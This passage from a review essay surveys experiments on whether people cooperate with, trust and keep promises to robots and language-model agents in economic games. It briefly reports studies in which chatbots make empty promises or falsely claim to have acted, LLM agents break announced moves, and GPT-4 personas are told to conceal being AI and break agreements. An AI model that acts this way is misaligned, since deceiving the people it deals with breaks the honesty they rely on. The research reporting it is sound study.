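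The sample is also too small to say much about any single game. Crandall and colleagues compared how quickly pairs settled into cooperation using 36 pairings of each kind, or 12 per game if they spread them evenly. If half of 12 pairs cooperate, the 95% margin of error is about 28 percentage points either way, so the study could easily have missed a sizeable difference between S# and people in the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation also depends on both players' choices, so its doubling does not show how much more often the human player cooperated.

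### Which phrases helped

The phrases grew out of earlier work with a small humanoid robot called Nao. In *Learning to Interact with a Human Partner* (2015), Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues had Nao speak for a version of S++. They distinguished feedback, which comments on what has happened ("You jerk!" or "Excellent!"), from planning, which proposes what should happen next ("Let's cooperate with each other", followed by a threat to punish refusal). The robot ignored what the participants said.

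Participants played two games of just over 50 rounds each. One was a maze with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 16 points if both cooperated and 7 if both defected, while a lone defector got 22 and the cooperator got 0. The other was the Block Game, in which two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three. A player scores points if the three blocks share a colour, share a shape or have nothing in common, and loses points otherwise. The three squares are worth 40 points and the three triangles 10, so players who take turns getting the squares and the triangles average 25 each per round. A safer plan, in which both collect blocks that have nothing in common, gives each player 18 points every round.

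The table shows how many of 12 pairs ended up at the best joint outcome in each condition. The half counts come from the published tallies.

| Pair | Maze prisoner's dilemma | Block Game |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, silent | 3 | 2 |
| Two people, talking freely | 12 | 7 |
| Person and program, silent | 5 | 1.5 |
| Person and robot, feedback only | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Person and robot, feedback and planning | 9.5 | 9 |

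Feedback alone did little, while feedback and planning together brought most pairs to the best outcome. Over the last ten rounds, the program earned significantly more with both than in silence (p = 0.003), but feedback alone did not significantly raise its earnings above those in silence (p = 0.234). No condition had planning without feedback, so the study cannot show whether planning alone would have been enough.

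It is much less clear how talk affects the gap between human pairs and pairs with the machine. In the maze, talk brought 9 more human pairs to mutual cooperation but only 4.5 more pairs with the machine, so pairs with the machine went from slightly ahead to behind. In the Block Game, talk helped 7.5 more pairs with the machine and 5 more human pairs. Each condition had 12 pairs and the two games gave opposite results, so the data don't show whether talk helps one kind of pair more. The comparison is also complicated because people could say whatever they liked, while the robot had a script. Participants could see that the talking robot was a robot, but the silent program's identity was hidden. Knowing that their partner was a robot should, if anything, have lowered cooperation, so this difference is unlikely to explain the rise in cooperation with the machine.

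Three years later, Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues (2018), in *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games*, tested whether the tone of the phrases matters. They wrote a polite version of the program's speech based on Dale Carnegie's self-help book, a rude version, and a neutral one that stated facts without emotion. After a defection, the polite version might call the choice "totally understandable", the rude one might reply "selfish traitor!", and the neutral one might say "that was not what I expected". All three proposed plans in the same words. A fourth version sent no messages but still responded to the partner's proposals.

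At the Masdar Institute in Abu Dhabi, 96 people played four 50-round games, each with a different version of the program, without knowing whether their partner was a person or a machine. They cooperated less with the silent version than with any of the speaking ones, including the rude one (p < 0.001 for each). The polite and neutral versions did about equally well on every measure. People rated the rude version's character lower than that of the polite or neutral one, but they did not cooperate noticeably less with it.

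A second experiment, with 48 people at Brigham Young University in Utah, compared the polite version of S# with three versions that could neither propose plans nor understand the partner's proposals. The polite version drew more cooperation than all three (p < 0.001 for each). One of the three was just as friendly and made general appeals such as "let's cooperate so we don't hurt each other", but it did no better than silence on any measure.

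The experiment doesn't show whether announcing plans or responding to them mattered more, because Oudah and colleagues removed both abilities together. Other results suggest that announcing mattered more. The Nao robot ignored everything people said and still did well, whereas the silent version in Abu Dhabi responded to proposals and drew the least cooperation.

### Strategy signals and personal remarks in the Block Dilemma

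*Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (Whiting, Gautam and colleagues, 2020) later varied plans and sociability separately, using a robot that people could see and talk to. The robot, Tibor, was an arm with a screen for a face and a gripper for picking up the blocks. The game was the Block Dilemma, a 15-round version of the Block Game played for real money. S# made Tibor's choices.

The researchers switched two sets of signals on or off, which gave four conditions for 45 participants. Strategy signals were Tibor's proposals and its statements of what it expected from its partner. Personal touch signals were remarks about feelings and surroundings, facial expressions, and eyes that followed the person's movements. In all four conditions, people could speak to Tibor in set phrases, and S# took their proposals into account.

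Without either kind of signal, people and Tibor cooperated in only about 25% of rounds, less than half the rate in each of the other three conditions. Strategy signals significantly increased both overall cooperation (p = 0.009) and use of the most profitable plan, in which the players take turns getting the squares (p = 0.003). Personal touch alone also raised overall cooperation compared with no signals (p = 0.007), though the evidence that it helped pairs reach the most profitable plan was weaker (p = 0.061). The groups were small, with 12 people in the condition without signals and 11 in the one with personal touch alone, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of how large the effects were.

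The success of personal touch seems to conflict with the Utah result, where friendly talk without plans had no detectable effect. This may be because Tibor's face also conveyed information about its strategy. Whiting and colleagues matched its expressions to the internal state of S#, so participants could see from an angry face that the program was dissatisfied and might change course. People could also still propose plans to Tibor, while the friendly program in Utah could not understand proposals.

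Sociability may also matter more in some games than in others. Zanatto, Patacchiola and colleagues found in *Investigating cooperation with robotic peers* (2019) that people preferred a more human-like robot when payoffs were low and a mute, non-interactive one when payoffs were high. In both cases, people rewarded a cooperative robot and punished a selfish one.

Most people thought of the profitable plan without Tibor's help. Of the 45 participants, 36 proposed or agreed to take turns getting the squares at some point. Among these 36 pairs, 23 of the 28 in which Tibor gave signals of either kind eventually took turns, compared with 3 of the 8 in which it gave none. In one of the pairs that failed, the person carried out the plan while Tibor tried to keep the squares for itself. In two others, the person proposed taking turns and then refused to give Tibor its turn. The signals seem to have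 mattered most in getting both sides to act on a plan that people had already found.

Tibor's proposals were often unfair. In 12 of the 22 games with strategy signals, it proposed that it should always get the squares, while people made that demand for themselves in 4. Strategy signals raised people's earnings from $0.46 to $0.76 a round and Tibor's from $0.76 to $1.04, so the machine's lead hardly changed.

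### Whether the words or the conduct did the work

Whiting and colleagues also ran the game with 20 pairs of people. Those who could not communicate never settled on taking turns getting the squares, but they still cooperated in most rounds by choosing the safer plan. S# does not consider the safer plan early on, because the plan's payoff is below the program's aspiration level. Two copies of S# therefore often learned to take turns even without communicating, but a person and a silent S# tended to pursue different plans and end up fighting.

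To check whether people were reacting to the robot itself, the researchers repeated the silent game with 10 participants whose human partner secretly picked the blocks S# selected. The games looked much like those with the silent robot. These pairs fought significantly more than ordinary human pairs (p = 0.014) and cooperated less, a difference that was marginally significant (p = 0.087). The program's strategy seems to explain much of the shortfall in cooperation in this game, but ten people are too few to rule out a further effect of knowing that the partner is a robot.

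Tibor's success is therefore limited evidence about the gap. A message that reveals the machine's plan can resolve a clash of plans, but it helps less against the deliberate exploitation that Karpus and colleagues found. Whiting and colleagues also did not test a human partner who sent Tibor's scripted messages, so they could not measure whether the same signals would have helped a person more.

Oudah and colleagues' Abu Dhabi experiment gives the best evidence on how words and conduct combine, because half of the participants faced a more lenient program, EEE#. It had the same phrases and strategies as S# but used a different rule to choose among the strategies. After being exploited, S# defected in the next round 76% of the time and EEE# 27%.

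When the programs used polite or neutral phrases, S# drew more cooperation than EEE# (p = 0.017 and p = 0.044, respectively). When they were silent, EEE# drew more (p = 0.031), and S# had more rounds that went badly for both players than any other version of either program. People may see retaliation as enforcing a deal if it comes with a warning and an offer to start again, but as hostility if it comes without explanation. These results suggest that announcing a plan helps more when the program also enforces it, and that a program that punishes readily has more need to explain itself.

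It is harder to tell whether S#'s honesty matters. Crandall and colleagues credit part of its success to its habits of usually doing what it proposes and rarely abandoning cooperation once both sides have settled into it. Many of their human players had neither habit. The researchers estimate that if people had kept their word and stuck with established cooperation, human pairs could have done nearly as well as two copies of S#, which cooperated more than any other pairing. But the estimate assumes that nothing else about people's play would have changed. None of these experiments had S# announce one strategy and follow another, so they cannot separate the effect of a clear plan from that of a truthful one. In Crandall and colleagues' study, messages doubled mutual cooperation between people even though a sizeable share broke their commitments.

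## Promises made by machines

When S# proposed a deal, it described the strategy it was already following. A promise commits the sender to a particular choice, and a listener who believes it may take a risk because of it. Cominelli, Feri and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction*, tested whether people trust a robot more after hearing one. They borrowed eight sentences that people had written to each other in an earlier experiment with a trust game. In that game the listener chooses In or Out, and a listener who chooses In can gain only if the speaker then rolls a die. Half of the sentences contained a promise to roll. These are typical:

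| Kind of message | Wording |
|---|---|
| Good wishes | "Good luck!" |
| Advice | "Please choose IN, so we both earn more money." |
| Odds | "chances of the die coming up other than 1 are 5 in 6" |
| Promise | "I will roll the dice" |
| Promise | "Choose In and I will Roll. You have my word." |

Cominelli and colleagues classed the wishes, the advice and the odds as empty messages. But a trusting listener could take the advice or the odds as a hint that the speaker will roll, because both players earn more only if the speaker does. The experiment therefore measures the effect of an explicit commitment compared with encouragement, which is probably smaller than its effect compared with silence.

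### The trust game and why people keep promises

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, designed the game and ran it with students in California. Payoffs are in dollars.

| Choices | First mover gets | Second mover gets |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 5 | 5 |
| In, then Don't Roll | 0 | 14 |
| In, then Roll | 12 with probability 5/6, otherwise 0 | 10 |

A first mover who gets nothing cannot tell whether the second mover chose not to roll or the die came up 1. Rolling gives the first mover 10 on average, so the first mover expects to earn more from In than from Out only if the chance of Roll is above one half. A selfish second mover does not roll, because that gives 14 instead of 10. A first mover who foresees this chooses Out, and each gets 5 instead of about 10. Choosing In shows trust, and only the second mover has to resist a temptation.

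When second movers could send a written message first, the share of first movers choosing In rose from 56% to 74%, and the share of second movers choosing Roll rose from 44% to 67%. Messages from first movers had no detectable effect. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version in which Out paid each player 7. Across both versions, first movers chose In 79% of the time after a promise and 37% otherwise, while second movers chose Roll 79% of the time if they had promised and 33% if they had not. People decided for themselves whether to promise, so the difference in rolling may partly reflect who makes promises. The difference doesn't seem to come from worry about what the experimenter will think, because *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the experiment with a double-blind procedure and found statistically indistinguishable results.

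Charness and Dufwenberg explain these results by guilt aversion, a dislike of falling short of what others expect. Suppose the second mover believes the first mover expects Roll with probability τ. The first mover then expects 10τ dollars, and gets nothing if the second mover doesn't roll. If γ measures sensitivity to guilt, the second mover values Don't Roll at 14 − 10γτ dollars and prefers Roll when 10γτ exceeds 4. With γ = 0.6 and τ = 50%, guilt is equivalent to losing 3 dollars, so the second mover chooses Don't Roll. If a promise raises τ to 80%, guilt rises to 4.80 dollars and the same person rolls.

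The other explanation is that people dislike breaking their word, whatever anybody expected of them. Lying then lowers the second mover's utility by a fixed amount, c, and the second mover keeps the promise if c is more than 4.

A promise changes expectations and creates an obligation at the same time, so the two accounts are hard to separate. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated them in an experiment with 192 students in Jena. Pairs exchanged messages before a random draw picked one of them to decide whether to roll a die. Vanberg then gave half of the deciders a new partner, who did not know about the switch and had usually received a promise from someone else. Deciders who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time with their original partner, but 54% of the time with a new partner who had received somebody else's promise. They thought both kinds of partner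 had about the same expectations. People therefore seem to care about keeping their own word, and not only about what the other person expects.

Other evidence favours the view that people keep promises to avoid guilt. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) let second movers send only a bare promise or nothing, and people behaved much as they did without messages. Promises that machines make in stock phrases may also have little effect.

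### Whether a machine can give its word

A program has neither motive, though a designer can write a rule that makes it always do what it has said, which would be more dependable than guilt. Listeners usually can't see the rule, and Cominelli and colleagues suggest that they guess by resemblance: the more human a robot seems, the more a listener credits it with a human dislike of lying, and so with a high c. (Whether people keep their own promises to machines is a separate question.)

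Feelings may not be the right test of whether a machine can make a promise. According to *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a philosophical paper on language models, the validity of a statement that commits the speaker depends on whether the speaker honours it, and conversational agents are well placed to make some such statements but not others. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) add a prior condition from the philosophy of language: the speaker must be able to do what is promised. A chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it makes an empty promise if it offers to send a reminder tomorrow. When four small open-weight models had no tools, 45.9% of their replies to requests for things they could not do contained an empty promise or a false claim to have acted already. For the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol the figure was 4.4%. Among people, Ederer and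 Schneider found in *Trust and Promises over Time* that messages, mostly promises, raised trust by about half even when three weeks passed before the second mover had to act.

This difficulty disappears in a short game, because the machine only has to pick one of two options a few minutes later. It still matters whether the promise affects the choice, and in Cominelli and colleagues' robot it apparently did not.

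### A robot, an actress and a speaker box

The robot, called FACE, has the realistic head of an adult woman. Its control system tracks a "mood", which shifts with how the person in front of it behaves. The robot rolled if the mood was positive, did not roll if it was negative, and chose at random if it was neutral. The published rule does not depend on which sentence the robot had spoken, so someone who knew the rule would have had no reason to treat the promise as information about whether the robot would roll. Participants knew only that the machine decided for itself according to its own rules.

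The 162 participants were students at the University of Pisa. Each played once, for euros, as the first mover with one of three senders: the robot, the actress who had recorded its speech, or a speaker box that played the same recordings and used the same decision rule. The actress wore the robot's hair and clothes and kept her face still. She could choose whether to roll and kept what she earned, but she had to speak the sentences assigned to her. The table gives the share of participants who chose In, with the number of people in brackets.

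| Sender | Empty message | Promise | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 76% (25) | 84% (25) | 80% |
| Actress | 54% (26) | 68% (22) | 60% |
| Speaker box | 74% (31) | 79% (33) | 77% |

Promises had no significant effect for any of the three senders. The rate was higher after a promise for all three, and pooling the senders gives 68% after an empty message and 78% after a promise. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −4 to 23 points, so the data are compatible with both a useful effect and no effect.

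Cominelli and colleagues' main result comes from dividing participants by how human they had rated the sender. Among those who gave the actress a high rating, 8 of 15 chose In after an empty message and 12 of 14 after a promise (one-sided p = 0.030). Among those who gave the robot a high rating, 11 of 13 chose In after an empty message and 10 of 10 after a promise. There was no such pattern for the speaker box.

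The evidence for the robot is very thin. Cominelli and colleagues report p = 0.097 from a one-sided test of proportions and p = 0.000 from a permutation test, which shuffles people between the groups to see how often chance alone produces so large a difference. But only two of the 23 people chose Out, and shuffling puts both of them in the empty-message group about 31% of the time, so the permutation test should have given a value near 0.31. Participants rated the sender after making their choice, so some may have judged the robot more human because they had just decided to trust it. In that case, the rating can't explain the trust. The result for the actress is stronger, but part of the contrast comes from people who gave her a low rating. Of these, 3 of 8 chose In after a promise, compared with 6 of 11 without one.

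Participants trusted the actress less than the robot (60% against 80%, one-sided p = 0.030), the opposite of a machine penalty. Cominelli and colleagues acknowledge that an expressionless woman in a robot's wig is an unusual human partner, and she may have unsettled people. A simpler reason not to expect a penalty is that first movers had to predict whether their partner would roll, and people may reasonably think a robot has less use for an extra 4 euros than an actress does. In Karpus and colleagues' trust game, too, the machine penalty appeared among second players, a role that participants in Pisa never had.

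The pattern does not always hold. Dvorak and colleagues found that trust fell when ChatGPT made the partner's decision, though partners in their study did not send messages.

### When ChatGPT writes the promise and a person must keep it

A machine can also write a promise that a person sends and has to keep. *Trust in times of AI* (Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment with 1,082 people, using Charness and Dufwenberg's game with smaller payoffs in pounds. Second movers could not communicate in one condition, could write a message in another, and in a third could either write one or pick one of five promises composed by ChatGPT. Everybody in the third condition knew that the ready-made promises existed.

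The researchers explained the game to ChatGPT and asked for messages that would persuade a first mover to choose In, then for better ones in case the first mover remained doubtful. In a preliminary test, 99 people tried to tell ChatGPT's messages from human ones and averaged 3.23 correct answers out of 6, while guessing would average 3. The researchers selected promises that at least half of the readers had judged to be written by humans.

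| | No messages | Own messages | Own or ChatGPT's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First movers choosing In | 42% | 56% | 51% |
| Second movers choosing Roll | 46% | 66% | 76% |
| Second movers who promised | – | 56% | 82% |
| In after a promise | – | 62% | 57% |
| Roll after a promise | – | 79% | 78% |

Promises became much more common, and people kept them just as often. Of the 148 second movers who promised in the third condition, 129 used ChatGPT's words, and 78% of them rolled, compared with 79% of those who wrote their own. The researchers had predicted that less trustworthy people would be more likely to use ChatGPT's messages, but found no sign of it. People can evidently feel bound by a sentence picked from a list if they chose to send it. This is hard to square with the failure of bare promises in *Broken Promises*, though ChatGPT's messages contained longer arguments and senders were free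 to write something else.

The additional promises did not significantly increase trust. The 51% in the third condition does not differ significantly from the 56% with human messages (p = 0.362) or the 42% with none (p = 0.083). Bogliacino and colleagues conclude that the AI promises were more frequent but less believed, and that the two effects cancelled out. The drop in belief is modest and not firmly established. First movers who had received a promise put the chance of Roll at 57%, compared with 63% when all messages were human (p = 0.058). Promises that people in the third condition had written themselves were also believed less, which is unsurprising if readers could not tell who had written them.

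The larger change was in how first movers treated second movers who made no promise. With ChatGPT's help available, first movers who received no promise chose In only 27% of the time, compared with 49% when all messages were human. Yet a missing promise had become a weaker sign that someone would cheat. People who promised were 30 points more likely to roll than people who didn't when all messages were human, and 14 points more likely when ChatGPT's help was available. Only 33 people made no promise in the ChatGPT condition, however. First movers seem to have assumed that anyone who wouldn't even click on a promise planned to cheat, and they were mostly wrong. Since 76% of second movers rolled, choosing In would have earned £1.90 on average, compared with £1.25 for Out.

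These results concern who or what wrote a promise. The partner was always a person, so they provide little evidence about the gap between cooperation with people and cooperation with machines. Greevink (2023), in *AI-Powered Promises*, registered a similar trust game in Amsterdam in which 160 of 320 students would use GPT-4 directly to draft messages instead of choosing them from a list, but the registry entry lists no results.

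### Chatbots that make promises and act on them

Newer experiments let a language model both write the message and make the choice. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 975 people played a game in which candidates competed for a selector's trust. The selector asked two candidates one question, read their replies, and then either kept 10 points or gave them to one candidate. Points given to a candidate tripled, and the candidate decided how many of the 30 to return. In the mixed groups, half of the candidates were bots running GPT-4o, which received the rules of the game and a persona but no advice on how to play.

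When nobody knew which candidates were bots, the bots returned 19.1 points on average and the humans 11.4. The bots' returns also matched their promises more closely. Selectors still chose bots and humans about equally often. They attributed some of the bots' generosity to humans and some of the humans' broken promises to bots.

When icons identified the bots, selectors at first preferred humans and later preferred bots. In the first two rounds they chose a bot 36% of the time and a human 53%, even though they did not expect the bots to return less. In the second half of the ten-round game they chose bots 54% of the time and humans 39%. By then they believed bots' promises in full and discounted those of humans. A repeat with 18 rounds gave the same reversal. The initial gap thus looks more like a preference for dealing with people than like distrust of bots, and experience of kept promises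 overcame it. Every candidate could talk, so the experiment can't show how much the promises contributed beyond the returns themselves.

GPT-4o's reliability in that game may not extend to other models or other games. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models that they had publicly announced a certain move, then let them choose in private. The models chose a different move in 56.6% of scenarios. This figure probably overstates how readily they break their word, because the researchers assigned the announcements and instructed the models to maximise their own payout.

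In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let three models write their own announcements over ten rounds, in groups made up entirely of models. The share of broken announcements ranged from 0% to 98.6%, depending on the model and the game. In a public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 broke nearly all of their announcements in the first round, but at most about one in ten by the end. Llama 4 Maverick broke more than 80% throughout. Broken announcements were not always selfish. In a game where diners split the bill equally, Llama's agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left the whole table better off.

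## Agreements people make with machines and then break

The models in Shi and colleagues' games broke agreements with other models. When a model and a person agree to cooperate, the person is more likely to defect. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 Chinese students talked to a partner before each of ten prisoner's dilemmas. Some of the machine partners never broke an agreement and others broke most of theirs, but the students broke more agreements than their machine partners did, whichever kind they played with.

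Talk can fail to produce cooperation because the players never reach an agreement or because they reach one and break it. In this experiment, the students made agreements with machines at least as readily as with people. Nearly all of the machine penalty arose afterwards, when the students chose whether to cooperate.

### Ten rounds with ten strangers

In each round a student met a new, anonymous partner. Both players wrote a message, read the other's, and wrote one more. They then chose whether to cooperate or defect, and saw each other's choice. If both cooperated, each earned 70 points, and if both defected, each earned 40. If only one cooperated, the cooperator earned 10 and the defector 80. When the partner cooperates with probability p, a player who cooperates earns 30 − 20p points less on average than one who defects. A promise that the player fully believes can therefore shrink this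 gap from 30 points to 10, but defecting still earns more. Students who exploited a trusting partner gained those 10 points, which were worth 0.6 yuan, about 1% of the average payout.

The researchers told half of the students whether their partners were "humans" or "intelligent machines". They told the other half only that a partner could be either. In each half, 144 students played with other people and 144 with each of three kinds of machine. Wang and colleagues focus on the 576 students who were told what their partners were.

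OpenAI's GPT-4 played all the machine partners, and the three kinds differed only in a short description of a persona:

- The selfish agent had one aim, its own payoff, and the prompt told it to disregard its partner's payoff and feelings.
- The cooperative agent was to maximise both players' payoffs, and to assist its partner without competing.
- The fair agent was to maximise its own payoff while also caring about fairness and about its partner's payoff and feelings, though less than about its own.

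Each agent had to work through the possible outcomes, pick the pair of choices that best suited its persona, and then write a message of at most 20 words to persuade its partner. The prompts included no instruction to propose cooperation or to keep or break a promise, but they did instruct every agent not to reveal that it was an AI assistant, even in games where the student already knew.

*Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (2024), an early version of the study, reports how the personas behaved in simulations without people. When they could not send messages, only the fair agent's behaviour depended much on its partner's. It cooperated 96% of the time with a program that always cooperated and 41% of the time with one that always defected. The cooperative agent cooperated at least 95% of the time with every partner, and the selfish agent at most 5%. Messages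 made the fair agent more lenient, raising its cooperation with selfish agents from 44% to 77%.

### Agreeing and keeping

Judges trained in game theory read all the conversations and found that the students said they intended to cooperate 83% of the time and the agents, including the selfish ones, at least 99% of the time. The table shows what happened next among the students who knew their partner's nature. Its first three columns of figures come from the supplement to a later preprint of the study, *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*.

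| Partner | Conversations ending in an agreement to cooperate | Students who then defected | Partners who then defected | Students' cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 75.5% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 43–54% |
| Fair agent | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% | 39–50% |
| Cooperative agent | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0% | 26–37% |
| Selfish agent | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% | 17–28% |

The last column gives ranges because Wang and colleagues plot the cooperation rates without printing the numbers. They do report that cooperation was 3.8 points lower with the fair agent than with human partners, 16.9 points lower with the cooperative agent and 26.5 points lower with the selfish one. The ranges follow from these differences and the other columns. With the selfish agent, students agreed to cooperate and did so in 17% of rounds (79.7% × 20.8%), so their cooperation rate was at least 17%, and the rate with humans was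 at least 43%. With the fair agent, they kept an agreement in 38% of rounds and had none in 12.5%. Even if they cooperated in every round without an agreement, their cooperation rate was at most 50%, and the rate with humans was at most 54%.

The shortfall was 0.97 standard deviations with the selfish agent and 0.52 with the cooperative one, both highly significant. With the fair agent it was 0.11 (p = 0.3).

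The shortfall in cooperation comes almost entirely from broken agreements. Students agreed and then cooperated in 41% of rounds with humans, 38% with the fair agent, 26% with the cooperative agent and 17% with the selfish agent. These rates differ by about as much as the overall cooperation rates, so behaviour in rounds without an agreement explains little of the shortfall.

Students cooperated with the fair agent about as often as with a human. They reached more agreements with it but broke a larger share of them, and these two differences nearly cancelled out. If they had kept their agreements with the fair agent as often as those with people, they would have agreed and cooperated in 48% of rounds instead of 38%. There was therefore still a machine penalty in how often people kept their promises, though it hardly showed in the overall cooperation rate.

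This doesn't prove that people take a promise to a machine less seriously, because the fair agent may have been good at getting a "yes" from students who meant to defect anyway. If all the additional agreements came from such students, the share of broken agreements would rise from 45% to 53% without any change in people's attitudes to promises. That is about two thirds of the way to the observed 57%. For the cooperative agent, the same calculation gives only 49%, far short of the observed 68%.

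The reported rate of agreements with humans may also be slightly too low. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between 75.5% with humans and 81.1% with the cooperative agent (p = 0.66), but with 720 and 1,440 conversations, a difference that large should be significant. If the true human rate is nearer 80%, the fair agent had less of an advantage in reaching agreements.

### Breaking faith with a partner that never does

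The cooperative agent kept every agreement, and students rated it the most trustworthy partner. On a scale from −3 to 3 it averaged 2.4, compared with 1.5 for the fair agent and −0.6 for human partners. Yet in 55% of rounds with it, a student agreed to cooperate and then defected, compared with 34% in human pairs. Distrust can't explain this, since students trusted this agent most. It looks like the exploitation that Karpus and colleagues found in games without communication, except that here the students had first agreed to cooperate.

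The students broke more agreements with every machine than with people, which fits the view that people keep promises mainly to avoid letting somebody down. They still kept about a third of their agreements with the cooperative agent, although breaking them carried no penalty and the partner was a program they would not meet again.

The students had a simpler reason to defect against the selfish agent. It promised to cooperate in nearly every conversation but defected after 72% of its agreements. Each student met ten selfish agents in a row and saw the result every time, so a few rounds were enough to learn that the next "intelligent machine" would probably break its agreement too. The games were one-shot, with a new partner each time, but students could still form an opinion about machines as a group.

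### Whether an occasional broken promise helps

Wang and colleagues attribute the fair agent's success to strong reciprocity, which combines a willingness to cooperate even when self-interest gives no reason to with a readiness to stop when others do not cooperate in return. They argue that people behave this way and that, of the three agents, the fair one comes closest to doing so. To support this, they fitted a curve relating each student's cooperation rate to how often the student's machine partners broke agreements. Cooperation rises as breaches go from none to a few, then falls steeply. On the usual reading of the published coefficients, it peaks when agents break about 18% of their agreements, and the odds of cooperation there are about 27% higher than with agents that never break one.

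But the curve mixes the three personas. Every student who played with the cooperative agent saw no breaches or almost none. Many who played with the fair agent must have seen none either, because it broke only 9.6% of its agreements, and if the breaches fell at random, about four in ten of its partners never saw one. The rise from no breaches to a few is therefore largely a comparison of the fair persona with the cooperative one, and these differ in much besides breaches. Students found the cooperative agent's messages clearer and more courteous, but they rated the agent itself less intelligent (−0.1 against 0.5 for the fair agent, on the same scale from −3 to 3).

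The difference in perceived intelligence may matter more than the breaches. In games with machines, students cooperated more when they thought their partner was intelligent, but their ratings of its trustworthiness did not predict cooperation. In games with people, perceived trustworthiness predicted cooperation and perceived intelligence did not. One explanation is that students exploited the cooperative agent because it seemed easy to fool. Wang and colleagues note that agents that broke more promises also seemed more intelligent, but the correlation is only 0.11, so breaches account for about 1% of the variation in perceived intelligence.

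The human partners don't fit the curve either. They broke 45% of their agreements, nearly five times the fair agent's rate, yet people cooperated with them at least as much as with the fair agent. The fitted curve predicts less cooperation with a machine that breaks 45% of its agreements than with one that never breaks any.

It is also unclear how a breach would make the next student cooperate. A student who expects the fair agent to defect one time in ten loses about 12 points on average by cooperating instead of defecting, compared with 10 points with an agent that never defects, so the financial reason to cooperate with the fair agent is slightly weaker. The fair agent also cannot punish a student for defecting, because the two never meet again. It can, however, react to the conversation. The prompt told each agent to weigh up whether to trust its partner, and the judges attributed the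 fair agent's breaches mainly to fear of being exploited and dislike of unequal outcomes. A student who sensed this wariness may have seen the fair agent as a partner with interests of its own, which would be a reason to treat it decently. That reason would depend on the agent's conditional cooperation and wouldn't require it to break any promises.

Some students did not know what their partner was, and their games partly test whether an agent's occasional breaches help cooperation. The fair agent broke 12.6% of its agreements in these games and the cooperative agent almost none, so any benefit from occasional breaches could have appeared here too. Cooperation with the two agents differed by only 4 points (p = 0.70).

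The experiment also ran in different cities, which makes comparisons between partners less secure. Among students who knew their partner's nature, those with fair agents were in Xi'an, and those with humans, cooperative agents or selfish agents were in Kunming. One of the two Xi'an groups was 78% women with an average age of 25, while the average ages in Kunming were between 20 and 22. Students in one city may also keep their word more often than students in the other. When students weren't told their partner's nature, the human pairs and the fair agents were both in Xi'an, and cooperation was only 2.2 points lower with the agent. This comparison is better evidence that the fair agent matches a human partner, although these students were told only that a machine might be involved. Even so, on average they rated human partners as human and agents as machines.

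Even then, "about as much" is imprecise. For the students who knew, the 95% interval for the 3.8-point difference runs from 5 points in the fair agent's favour to 13 points in the human's. The upper end is as large as the gap in Karpus and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational and that their design does not separate strong reciprocity from ordinary reciprocity. A proper test would keep the persona and its messages the same and vary only how often the agent breaks an agreement. The choice of model may also matter. In the study's simulations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke the most promises and GPT-4 the fewest when given the same fair persona, but only GPT-4 played against people.

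Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, came closer to testing whether machines need a way to retaliate. Nearly 2,000 people played a public goods game over several rounds. Letting players reward each other, or letting them punish each other, raised cooperation with partners they assumed to be machines but did not remove the machine penalty. Giving players both options did. The result supports the idea that people cooperate more with a machine when their own conduct has consequences. However, rewards and punishments change what players earn, whereas a broken promise by a stranger who never returns does not reward or punish the student's own choice.

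### What a conversation adds in a single encounter

Wang and colleagues report cooperation rates only for games with messages. Their students also played ten rounds without messages, half of them before the rounds with messages and half after, but the article does not cover those rounds. It therefore cannot show whether conversation narrowed the gap.

In the second experiment of *People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models* (Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov, 2025), 192 people played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against either a human or a language model, and half of them could communicate with their opponent first. Communication raised the likelihood of cooperation by 88%, equally for both kinds of opponent. Even so, cooperation with the language model stayed about 10 to 15 percentage points below cooperation with a human.

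The 88% presumably refers to odds, because a literal rise of that size would push any cooperation rate above 53% past 100%. An 88% rise in odds would move someone from a 50% chance of cooperating to about 65%. The experiment found an equal increase with both kinds of partner, but the estimate is imprecise. If participants were evenly split, each condition had 48 people, and the 95% margin of error for the interaction effect is nearly 30 percentage points either way. The experiment could therefore have missed quite a large difference in how much talking increases cooperation with each kind of partner. It does rule out the idea that talking with a machine is useless in a single encounter, which was a reasonable worry if promises only work between people who can feel guilt.

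The remaining gap of 10 to 15 points is between the 4 points that Wang and colleagues found with the fair agent and the 17 points they found with the cooperative one. The two studies suggest that what the machine is like affects the gap at least as much as whether it can talk. People could still cooperate much less with a chatbot than with each other, even if it were fluent and honest and reached an agreement in four out of five conversations.

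### Promises to a partner who comes back

In 1996, Kiesler, Sproull and Waters published a prisoner's dilemma experiment with people and human-like computers, which Wang and colleagues count among the studies that document the machine penalty. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), Ng had participants play six trials of the game with a partner that was either a human or a communicative AI, and either cooperative or not.

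| Step in Ng's experiment | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Cooperated in turn when the partner proposed cooperation on the first trial | 80–90% |
| Kept the promise | More than 75% |
| Proposed, committed and cooperated when the partner kept its commitments throughout | About 60–80% |

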